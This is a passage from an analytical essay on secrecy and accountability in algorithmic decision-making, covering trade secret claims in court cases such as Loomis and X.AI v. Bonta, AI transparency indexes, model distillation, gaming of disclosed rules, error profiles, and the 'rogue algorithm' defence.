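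Part of Wexler's argument is that the trade secret privilege developed in civil disputes, where the person asking for a secret might well be a competitor, and is much newer in criminal cases. In 2015 a California appeals court applied it against Martell Chubbs, who was charged with a 1977 murder. The court denied him the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA from the scene. According to Wexler, this was apparently the first appellate decision to uphold the privilege in a criminal case.

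She also argues that the privilege gives companies more protection than trade secret law itself does. Trade secret law punishes people who acquire or reveal a secret improperly. A defence expert who read source code under a court order and told nobody else would be doing nothing improper, but the privilege still blocks the expert's access.

Wexler argues that courts can already protect source code with a protective order, under which named people can see material for the purposes of a case and face punishment if they use it for anything else. This is her response to the usual objection that code may leak, and that a developer who fears this may stop selling to the police and the courts. Civil courts rely on such orders when two direct competitors sue each other. A competitor has far more reason to misuse a secret than a man defending himself against a murder charge, so it is hard to see why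 a protective order would not be enough in his case too. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court, in *State v. Pickett*, gave a defendant's experts access under a protective order to the source code of TrueAllele, the same program as in Chubbs's case.

Wexler's proposal would have helped Loomis only if he could also afford an expert to interpret what Northpointe handed over. It would do nothing for people like OQ, who are not on trial. However, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a regulator or court, rather than the company, must weigh the company's trade secrets against these people's right to information.

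### Secrets that no rival wants

Northpointe could at least say that a rival might copy its weights. Trade secret law used to deal mostly with that kind of threat, from competitors or from departing employees who took something valuable to one. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), Katyal and Charles Tait Graves, a trade secrets lawyer, argue that companies now also use it to keep information from regulators, journalists and the public, including information that is merely embarrassing. Workforce diversity figures, for example, may hurt a company's reputation, but a competitor can't use them to build a better product.

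The legal test should exclude such claims, because information qualifies as a trade secret only if other people could profit from it. But a company can usually think of some way they could. It might say that a rival would use the diversity figures to recruit the company's staff. Unless someone goes to court, nobody rules on whether that explanation is plausible.

An algorithm's error profile raises the same problem, even though it gives a rival little to copy. SCHUFA might lose customers if it published a high error rate, and it could argue that avoiding this loss is the economic value of keeping the rate secret. If courts accepted this argument, a company with a worse product would have a stronger claim to secrecy.

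### X.AI v. Bonta

Loomis had to fight a secrecy claim by a company that never appeared in court. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had the burden of proof when it went to court to defend its own secrets, and it did badly.

xAI was challenging a California law on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar material. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites if Californians can use the system, whether or not they pay. It reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size and purpose, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether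 they contain copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. Systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence are exempt. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general statute on unfair competition.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, over the state's training data law. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A day later, xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them.

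xAI claimed, among other things, that California was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The owner's case depends largely on whether it could reasonably have expected the information to stay confidential. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that this gives xAI some support, because the law covers models released before California enacted it. But the claim can succeed only if the information is a trade secret.

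Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal court for central California, was not persuaded that xAI had a trade secret to protect. On March 4, 2026 he refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended California's training data law during the case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he noted that xAI had described in its complaint how AI companies in general benefit from distinctive datasets. The company had not said that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. It had also conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Federal courts in California expect anyone claiming a trade secret to identify it precisely enough to separate it from what people in the field already know. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026)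 quotes Bernal as accepting that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he objected to the company's "generalized, abstract pleading".

A company can't describe a secret in a public document without revealing it, but courts let parties file sensitive details under seal. xAI's case was also weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, apparently without trouble. Sokhansanj thinks that to win, xAI would probably have to show that compliance would harm it in a way it hadn't harmed those companies.

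xAI's other main claim was that California was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Much depends on how strong a justification the court requires from the state. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. Courts are more lenient still when a law only requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, a rule from the 1985 case *Zauderer*.

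Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI system to use, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its training data strained credulity. But he had too little evidence to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on speech, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. He also found it too early to accept the company's argument that the law was unconstitutionally vague. xAI objected that the statute does not define "dataset", though the company used the word freely in its own complaint.

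So Bernal did not hold that the law is constitutional, a point the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California answered that xAI had still not named a specific secret it would have to publish. Supporters of the state joined in, including the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), which compared the summaries to the list of ingredients on a food label. In its reply brief of September 2026, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by November 28. Meanwhile,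 the trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still post their summaries.

The speech claim could matter much more than the property claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for the company would endanger other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern the safety of the most advanced models. After such a ruling, companies that want to stay closed would also need trade secret law less. They could claim a right not to speak without showing, as trade secret law requires, that the information is valuable and that they took care to protect it. The claim would therefore cover the merely embarrassing information that Graves and Katyal worry about.

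If California wins, the public may still learn little. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as grouping its data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator can't tell from such a summary whether a developer used one of her drawings. If the state accepts summaries this general, both xAI's complaint about lost secrets and the state's claim of transparency are weak. SB 53 instead avoids the conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, which again makes the company the first judge of its own secrecy claim.

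### How closed the industry is

Companies can also withhold information without invoking any law, because nobody requires them to disclose it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, measures how much the developers of large general-purpose AI models disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, collected public information on the six without such a report, and gave all 13 companies a chance to respond.

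The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The 2025 edition has since been published in a journal and still appears to be the latest.

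Most of the fall in the average score comes from a change in the companies assessed, and harder indicators may explain part of the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored a different set of companies from the year before, including four newcomers: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average is about 49, compared with about 55 for the same nine companies the year before. The index explains that the researchers also changed the indicators for the first time that year and made several of them harder to satisfy.

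Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and the French developer Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for new questions alone to explain. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

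We can't tell from a low score why a company keeps quiet. It may be guarding a real trade secret, or worrying about copyright suits over its training data, or it may not have bothered. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose most of these things and stay in business, although IBM does not compete at the front of the field, where a rival would gain most from reading about a model. The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the rest for openness about what went into their models. There are only four of them, so this may be chance. But a business that buys a model can ask questions before it signs a contract and go elsewhere if it dislikes the answers, which OQ could not do with SCHUFA.

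## Do innovation and gaming justify the secrecy?

A formula can qualify as a trade secret even if only its owner gains from the secrecy. To justify the secrecy, the owner has to show that other people gain too. One common argument is that without secrecy, rivals would copy expensive work and nobody would pay for more of it. Another is that applicants who could read a rule would game it, by changing what the algorithm measures to get a better result without deserving it. Some philosophers add that people demand more openness from algorithms than they ever did from the people who used to make the same decisions.

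### The case for secrecy

Suppose a credit bureau spends €10 million finding out which facts about borrowers predict default, and the resulting formula fits on one page. If the law made the bureau publish it, a rival could use the formula immediately and charge lenders less. A bureau that foresaw this would not spend the money. Borrowers would lose as well, because lenders would keep using a cruder formula and refuse more people who would have repaid.

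The gaming argument is most convincing where people have a strong motive to cheat and can easily change their behaviour. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, give examples before criticising the argument. The law professor Andrew Ferguson, for instance, predicts that criminals will stop using their own cars if the police monitor number plates automatically. The discussion site Reddit published its source code except for one component, "vote fuzzing", because spammers could have used it to wreck the site's voting system. Reddit's claim is more convincing than a similar one from a company that discloses nothing, since Reddit evidently wanted to be open.

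*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and his co-authors, reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people who make them. When a judge gives reasons for a sentence, we accept an account of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, and we don't ask what was happening in the judge's brain. Zerilli and his co-authors think an algorithm's owner should have to give the same kind of reasons. A regulator who insists on seeing an algorithm's inner workings may set a standard so high that it rules out an accurate tool and leaves the decision to a less accurate person.

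This is a good argument against making a lender trace every step inside a complicated model, but it does little to justify secrecy. A bank that employs loan officers usually has written lending guidelines, which a court can order it to produce, and a lawyer can question the officers under oath. A company that won't say what its score measures discloses less. Its mistakes also spread further, since a prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, while SCHUFA holds data on nearly every adult in Germany. An examiner can also learn things from a model that no loan officer could reveal, for example by submitting the same application a thousand times with one fact changed.

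Automated systems also still depend on human decisions. Cofone and Strandburg argue in their 2026 article that automation moves human discretion to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the data, the outcome to predict or the product to buy. Amazon, for example, trained its screening tool on the records of decisions by individual recruiters who had favoured men. Using those records was itself a human decision, and Amazon's managers could have explained it in ordinary language.

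### Copying a model through its outputs

Rivals do copy models, without needing the code. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, and that a competitor can acquire powerful abilities this way in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money needed to develop them.

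In September 2026, three American security agencies came to a similar view in a joint advisory on copying by Chinese developers (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory names six companies and concludes that copying has significantly shortened their development times and reduced their spending. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and the agencies have a national one, but a rival can clearly learn a great deal from a model's answers.

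This is much better evidence of copying than Northpointe or xAI offered for their secrets. But the copiers learned from answers that Anthropic sells to its customers, so keeping the code secret did not stop them. Better control over how people used the model apparently did help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. A company can adopt such defences and still publish how often its model is wrong. At most, a copier could use the error rates to decide which abilities were worth copying.

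Credit scores are harder to copy in this way. A chatbot will answer anybody's questions at length, while a credit bureau produces one number about one person, and lenders that receive many scores get them under contract.

### When secrecy pays for new work

Cofone and Strandburg argue that even where copying is easy, secrecy is worth having only if developers could not otherwise recover their costs. They accept that this may be true of a firm that sells a finished product in a competitive market, like the credit bureau with its one-page formula. It is not true of a government that builds its own system, because the public has already paid for the work and the government has no competitors. When an agency orders a custom system from a private firm, the price can include the cost of research. Private developers can also profit from being first, from products that become more useful as more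 people adopt them, or from patents and copyright.

The point about custom systems leaves out a cost. A firm that expects to resell its work to other agencies will charge the first one less, so it will probably charge more if it has to publish the work. Still, the higher price would appear in a budget, where taxpayers could see what openness cost them.

Cofone and Strandburg also explain why secrecy tends to last too long for decision-making systems. In most industries, a secret that takes rivals ten years to work out probably took its owner a lot of effort, so the difficulty of copying is a rough measure of the investment. But a lender collects repayment records in the ordinary course of lending, at little extra cost, and rivals can't easily get them. So the lender's formula stays exclusive for as long as its data does, even if the formula took little work to develop.

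Secrecy also makes it harder for the market to reward good work. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with some car repairs. A credit score is partly a credence good, because a lender never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. If buyers can't tell a good score from a mediocre one, the extra profits from secrecy may go to the company that is best at selling scores rather than the one that makes the best scores.

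The argument from innovation is therefore strongest for a system that makes few mistakes, because it probably took real investment to build and competitors would be tempted to copy it unchanged. For a system that makes many mistakes, Cofone and Strandburg think it would be "almost perverse" to protect the secret, since a poor system presumably cost little to create. But some things, such as violent crime, are so hard to predict that a firm could spend a fortune and still do badly. Even then, the firm has little to lose from copying, and publishing its work might save others from spending money on the same failed approach.

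An owner can't use this argument to hide the error profile, because nobody can tell whether the argument applies until they have seen it.

### When a known rule invites gaming

Gaming is possible because algorithms rely on proxies. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what a decision-maker wants to know, as past repayments are for future reliability. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a proxy leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

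- the proxy is loose enough that people can satisfy it without having the quality it stands for;
- the disclosure concerns something that people are able to change;
- changing it costs them less than the better result is worth to them;
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

They later illustrated the conditions with a charity that wants staff committed to community service and looks for volunteering on applicants' CVs. If it asks for ten hours in total, an applicant with no such commitment can do them in a weekend. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, or about 2,600 hours, hardly anyone will do it just to get the job. The second rule is both more accurate and harder to game because few people without the commitment would ever meet it.

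The risk of gaming is sometimes a real reason for secrecy. Suppose only members of a gang ever visit a certain house, so a visit is an almost perfect sign of membership. If the gang learns that the police are watching, it can move, or invite strangers to parties. Visits indicate membership only because of how the gang happens to use the house, which it can change whenever it likes. A lender that judges people by their music playlists, as in Pasquale's story about Alice, has much the same problem. It too has a real reason for secrecy, though it could also stop relying on playlists.

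The second condition alone rules out a good deal of gaming. Applicants can't change their age or their past convictions, and they have no control over which outcome the developer chose to predict. New York City officials have nevertheless defended secrecy about the city's school-assignment lottery, partly on the grounds that parents would game it. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Parents might be able to change how the priority rules apply to their child, but they can't change the random number.

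The fourth condition matters most to people like OQ. An applicant who lies about her work experience is gaming the system. One who takes a course in software that the job requires has become a better candidate. One who removes signs of her sex from her CV because the tool marks women down is correcting for the tool's mistake. An employer that sees only applicants changing their CVs to raise their scores may call all three gaming.

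The consumers who keep an expensive contract to protect their SCHUFA score don't fit the conditions neatly. Keeping the contract is gaming by the definition above, because it doesn't make them any more reliable. But they are also the people it harms most, and the fault seems to lie with a rule that penalises a sensible purchase.

Cofone and Strandburg point out that complexity also makes gaming harder. If a model combines hundreds of variables, an applicant who changes one of them can't be sure the score will rise. So an owner that calls its model too complex to explain can't easily argue that ordinary applicants would game it, although a specialist firm with many clients might. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone began the 2019 article because they suspected people sometimes used gaming "as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy.

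They acknowledge the danger of gaming. In their later article, they write that when a system is moderately accurate, a secret rule that people could game may be the best society can do, because a better rule would cost too much. They also expect richer people to be better at gaming than poorer people, so publishing a rule to protect a disadvantaged group could at first leave that group worse off.

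### Firms that would gain by publishing

Companies that fear gaming usually assume it would hurt them. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests that assumption with a mathematical model of hiring. The model distinguishes causal features, which make people better workers, from correlational features, which merely tend to occur in good workers. In the model, the firm gains from revealing its algorithm under a broad range of conditions. Its predictions can even become more accurate when the secret version relied largely on correlational features that applicants could easily acquire.

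A simpler, invented example shows how. An employer has 100 applicants, 50 strong and 50 weak. It gains 60 from hiring a strong applicant and loses 100 from hiring a weak one, and the job is worth 50 to whoever gets it. The employer's algorithm has found that 40 of the strong applicants play chess but only 10 of the weak ones do. Applicants can also take a training course, which requires time and effort equivalent to a loss of 20 for a strong applicant and 70 for a weak one.

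While the rule is secret, the employer hires the chess players and earns 1,400 (40 × 60 minus 10 × 100). A strong applicant doesn't know that chess counts, but she knows that four out of five people like her get hired. Taking the course could raise her chance from 80% to 100% at most. Since the job is worth 50 to her, that increase is worth at most 10, so she won't pay 20 for the course.

If the employer publishes the rule, everyone takes up chess or claims to, so chess no longer distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. The employer has to look at who took the course instead. Strong applicants now take it because it costs them 20 and the job is worth 50, while weak applicants would have to pay 70. The employer hires the 50 strong applicants and earns 3,000, even if the course taught them nothing. It earns more if the course made them better at the job.

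The applicants as a group do worse. Under secrecy they had 50 jobs, worth 2,500 in total, and paid for no courses. Afterwards they still have 50 jobs but have spent 1,000 on courses, which leaves them with 1,500. Ten weak applicants lose a job they would have had, and forty strong ones pay for a course they didn't previously need. Only the ten strong applicants who never played chess are better off.

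All this depends on what the course costs strong applicants. If it cost them more than 50, nobody would take it, and the employer would have destroyed a useful signal without getting another. The employer would then be right to keep its use of chess secret.

Wang and colleagues likewise find that applicants are not always better off when a firm reveals its algorithm. They advise firms to use transparency to push applicants to improve the features that matter. According to the published abstract of *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, the results hold under several extensions of the model, but they are still results about a model. The study also did not consider privacy or competition as reasons for secrecy, according to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. A firm could therefore gain from how applicants respond to a published rule but lose more to a rival that copies it.

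The study weakens the gaming argument, because some firms that refuse to publish their rules for fear of gaming are probably mistaken about their own interests. Critics of secrecy may still not welcome the result, because a person who learns the rule may have to pay to satisfy it, and so may everyone she competes with.

### A lender that profits from the worse rule

Cofone and Strandburg argue more broadly that owners should not decide whether the reasons for secrecy are good enough. They draw on the principal-agent problem from economics. For example, a homeowner (the principal) hires a builder (the agent) who knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests. The builder can save money on work that the plaster will hide. Cofone and Strandburg argue that anyone who uses an algorithm to make important decisions about people is in the builder's position, and the public is in the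 homeowner's.

It is easy to accept that a government agency works for the public, but harder to accept this of a lender with shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg answer that a lender works for the public only for certain purposes. The law already requires lenders, employers and landlords to serve public ends, for instance by not discriminating, and outsiders can't see how well they do it. A ban on discrimination arguably limits what lenders may do without making them agents of the public, but the case for disclosure doesn't require them to be agents. It rests only on the facts that other people bear some of the harm from a lender's mistakes and that the lender controls the information that would reveal those mistakes.

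A hypothetical example shows how a lender's interests can differ from those of its applicants. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, 800 would repay and 200 would default. The lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 500 on each default. A wrong refusal costs the applicant 150, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender can choose between two rules.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
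|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 200 |
| Lender's earnings | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Losses to wrongly refused applicants | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Earnings minus losses | 15,000 | 10,000 |

The lender will choose rule B. Compared with rule A, it turns away another 100 good customers, which costs the lender 10,000, but avoids another 40 defaults, which saves it 20,000. The wrongly refused applicants lose a further 15,000, which does not appear in the lender's accounts. The lender's choice is legal and ordinary, but it leaves the lender and applicants together 5,000 worse off.

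An outsider who looked at the lender's results would probably also prefer rule B, because it makes more money and about 6% of its borrowers default, compared with about 10% under rule A. Rule B also approves fewer people, but that could mean the lender is careful. Only the error profile shows that rule B refuses a quarter of the people who would have repaid, while rule A refuses an eighth. A rival would learn nothing from those figures about how the lender sorts its applicants, and they would not help anybody get a loan.

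Which rule is better depends on the harm each error does as well as on the error rates. If a wrong refusal cost the applicant less than 100, rule B would be better overall. The table also leaves out the harm a default does to the borrower, who may lose her savings or damage her credit record. If that harm came to more than 125 per default, rule B would again be better. People can reasonably disagree about these amounts, but they need the error profile to use them to compare the rules.

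The lender may not know the profile either. Under rule B it refuses 360 people and never learns that 200 of them would have repaid. It could estimate that number by lending to a random tenth of the people it meant to refuse. About 20 of these 36 people would repay and 16 would default, so the experiment would cost around 6,000. A profit-seeking lender has little reason to spend that much to discover a harm it doesn't pay for. A cheaper and less reliable method, which Cofone and Strandburg mention, is to review a sample of cases more closely.

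### Who should have to prove what

At present, critics usually have to show that a system is bad before they can see the evidence that would prove it. Cofone and Strandburg would instead require disclosure in stages. Every owner would first publish its system's error profile and outcomes for different groups. If these looked suspicious, the law would presume that the design served the owner at the public's expense, and the owner would have to justify it. An owner that couldn't would have to disclose more, to the public or to a narrower audience. An owner with no error profile would fail the first stage, and a regulator might ban the system until the owner produced one.

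An algorithm may deliberately, and rightly, make far more of one kind of mistake than another. Criminal courts, at least in theory, would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and a food aid agency should worry more about refusing a hungry family than about feeding one that could have managed. But the imbalance can also reflect which mistakes the algorithm's owner gets blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a program that predicted crimes for American police departments and was wrong in 99.4% to 99.9% of its predictions, depending on the type of crime. They think it could be so inaccurate because the police would complain if it missed a crime, while the people it wrongly brought under suspicion had no say.

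A single error rate for the whole population can hide large differences between groups. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a system is right about 97% of one group and 65% of another, yet its overall error rate is only 10%, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the population. Two groups can also have the same overall error rate but different kinds of mistakes. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and more often benefited white ones.

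The error profile can also show that an owner's concern about gaming is inconsistent with its past conduct. Gaming gets people approved who should have been refused. If an owner already approves many such people and has done little about it, its sudden concern about gaming is hard to believe. Rule B's owner would be more convincing, because it has clearly tried to keep bad borrowers out. But rule B also wrongly refuses many people, and disclosure could help a lot of them correct its mistakes.

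They go too far when they write that differences between groups' error profiles strongly suggest a principal-agent problem, and that equal profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing for each group and make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Some differences are therefore unavoidable, even for an honest designer. This is a serious objection to treating unequal error rates as proof of wrongdoing, but a weaker one to a presumption that the owner can rebut, since the owner could explain the arithmetic and show how often people in each group actually reoffend.

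Under the scheme, an honest owner with an unusual error profile would still have to spend time defending it, and a regulator would need staff who could tell a good defence from a bad one. The alternative is to leave the burden of proof with people like OQ, who have less money than SCHUFA and no access to its records.

### What each reason covers

The arguments about copying and gaming apply to some of the things an owner could disclose about a credit score and not to others.

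| What the owner could disclose | Would it help a rival to copy? | Would it help applicants to game? |
|---|---|---|
| That a score is in use | No | No |
| The inputs and their weights | Yes | Only where people can cheaply change an input |
| The training records themselves | Yes | Hardly |
| A general description of those records | Rarely | No |
| The outcome that the score predicts | Rarely | No |
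| The source code | Yes | Sometimes |
| The error profile | No | No |
| The reasons for one decision | Hardly, unless somebody collects thousands | Sometimes, but they also help people to correct mistakes |

The entry for a general description is open to dispute, since xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That could be true of a source nobody else has thought of, but the developer can leave that source out and still describe the rest.

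Even in the rows marked "yes", neither argument gives the owner much reason to withhold the weights from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Zerilli and his co-authors' comparison with human beings excuses an owner only from explaining how a complicated model turns its inputs into an output, and most of the table concerns other things.

Both arguments also weaken with time. Once lenders stop using the old SCHUFA score, nobody can game it. Rivals might still learn something from the old formula, but they can already read the simpler formula that SCHUFA now prefers.

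## The "rogue algorithm" defence

A company that has to reveal how often its system is wrong can still deny that the mistakes are its fault. The "rogue algorithm" defence is the claim, in court or in public, that a system acted on its own, so that its owner is not to blame. Set out as an argument, it looks like this:

- The system caused the harm.
- Nobody intended the harm.
- Nobody could have foreseen it.
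- People are to blame only for harms they intended or could have foreseen.
- So nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but people who use the defence rarely state them all. They say that there was a bug, that the model is too complex to predict, or that it performed within its expected error rate, and leave the audience to infer the rest. The first and third excuses conflict, because a bug is a departure from how a system should work, while an error within the expected rate is part of how it normally works.

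The defence also has to meet a higher standard in court than in public. A defendant has to connect it to a legal rule, for instance by arguing that an independent event broke the chain of causation, and the other side can demand evidence, whereas a press statement only has to direct attention elsewhere. The public version seems to be far more common. When California was considering a ban on the defence in court, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with it. Its one example of an attempt came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada.

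### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described most of these excuses in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which warned that computers were creating four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made all four barriers harder to overcome.

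Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action led most directly to an accident may not be the one who made the important decision. In machine learning, one team may choose the data and the outcome to predict, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it. These teams often start from a general-purpose model that a different company trained. If the finished system treats a group unfairly, the cause could be the data, the borrowed model, or the decision to use that model for a job its developer never considered. Cooper and colleagues think people can trace such harms to their causes with enough technical work.

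Bugs are a barrier to accountability because programmers regard them as inevitable, so the harm they do looks like bad luck. That view has changed for some bugs, which count as negligence now that there are better tools for finding them. Machine learning has made errors easier to excuse, because a statistical model always makes some mistakes and its developers can describe any one of them as part of the technology.

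People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Once they know the computer made the error, they tend to stop looking for a human cause. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If a hospital runs it on 10,000 scans, about 600 results will be wrong, and the developers can say it is performing as promised. If 900 are wrong, they can call the extra 300 a bug. Either way, nobody answers for the decision to rely on a 94% accurate detector. It may have been a good decision, since doctors might do worse, but then somebody should be able to defend it.

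The last barrier is ownership without liability, where it is clear who is responsible. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. SCHUFA took a similar position with OQ, although she had not signed a licence.

### Responsibility gaps and agency laundering

Nissenbaum mostly assumed that somebody was to blame and that the difficulty was finding them or making them answer. In 2004 another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible, because a learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, leaving neither its developer nor its owner with enough control over it. He called this a responsibility gap. His examples include a lift that adapts to traffic in a building and leaves an executive stranded, a cancer detector that raises many false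 alarms, and a robotic toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham return to the toy in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2021). Matthias asks who is responsible for the movement that knocked the child over. Rubel and colleagues ask about the decision to sell a toy big and mobile enough to do so, perhaps without testing whether it would. The manufacturer made that decision and can explain it, whatever the toy has learned since. Rubel and colleagues don't deny that real responsibility gaps may exist, but they point out that a manufacturer that says machine learning made the injury impossible to anticipate may be using that claim to hide its own part in the injury.

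They call this agency laundering, by analogy with the criminal who mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business. A person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

- it is morally responsible for some area, such as the staffing of a school district;
- it gives a process, a person or another body a causal part in what happens there;
- it presents that process or body, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
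- in doing so, it obscures how much it caused itself;
- as a result, it fails to give a proper account of things for which it is responsible.

Their simplest example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee of people who are certain to vote against it, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Another head of department expects the same vote but appoints a committee out of a belief in democratic government. This is ordinary delegation, because the second head has to explain only the decision to consult.

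Rubel and colleagues find laundering in Facebook's response to a 2017 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Reporters had discovered that advertisers could target a category called "Jew hater", which an algorithm had created from what users typed into their profiles. Facebook's system flagged the category's 2,200 or more members as too few for an effective campaign and suggested other categories to add. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that the company never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but object that Facebook explained how the algorithm had produced the category when it should have explained its own decision to sell advertising with so little human checking.

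Rubel and colleagues judge two of Uber's practices differently, though both persuade drivers to work longer. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal. Drivers may find this manipulative, but Uber has openly described it as an incentive, so it does not hide its own role. The app also tells drivers when to expect surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when demand exceeds supply. If enough drivers respond, supply rises and the surge disappears, sometimes before they pick up a passenger. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing and sent the messages, so they count this as laundering.

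In another case, the Houston school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a statistical program called EVAAS, which it defended as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even if it was, progress depends on much besides the teacher, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such test scores. The dismissed teachers were therefore told they were ineffective when the program had not established this.

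Rubel and colleagues clear the courts of blame in the *Loomis* case, because Wisconsin's judges may not base a sentence on a COMPAS score and must give independent reasons for the sentence. This seems too generous, because the rule can't ensure that the reasons judges give are their real ones. A judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons in a criminal record, and Rubel and colleagues concede that the trial judge might have been rationalising.

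Their definition also relies heavily on judgement, since people will disagree about what counts as a proper account. But it has a practical advantage over the debate about gaps, because we can ask whether Facebook explained its own decisions without first settling whether anybody could have predicted what its algorithm would do.

### What the owner decided, and what it could foresee

The defence's premise that the system caused the harm is usually true, but harm can have more than one cause. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, a later event can relieve a defendant of liability if it is independent enough of what the defendant did. A lightning strike might meet that test, but a model that the defendant trained and released to do a particular job is unlikely to.

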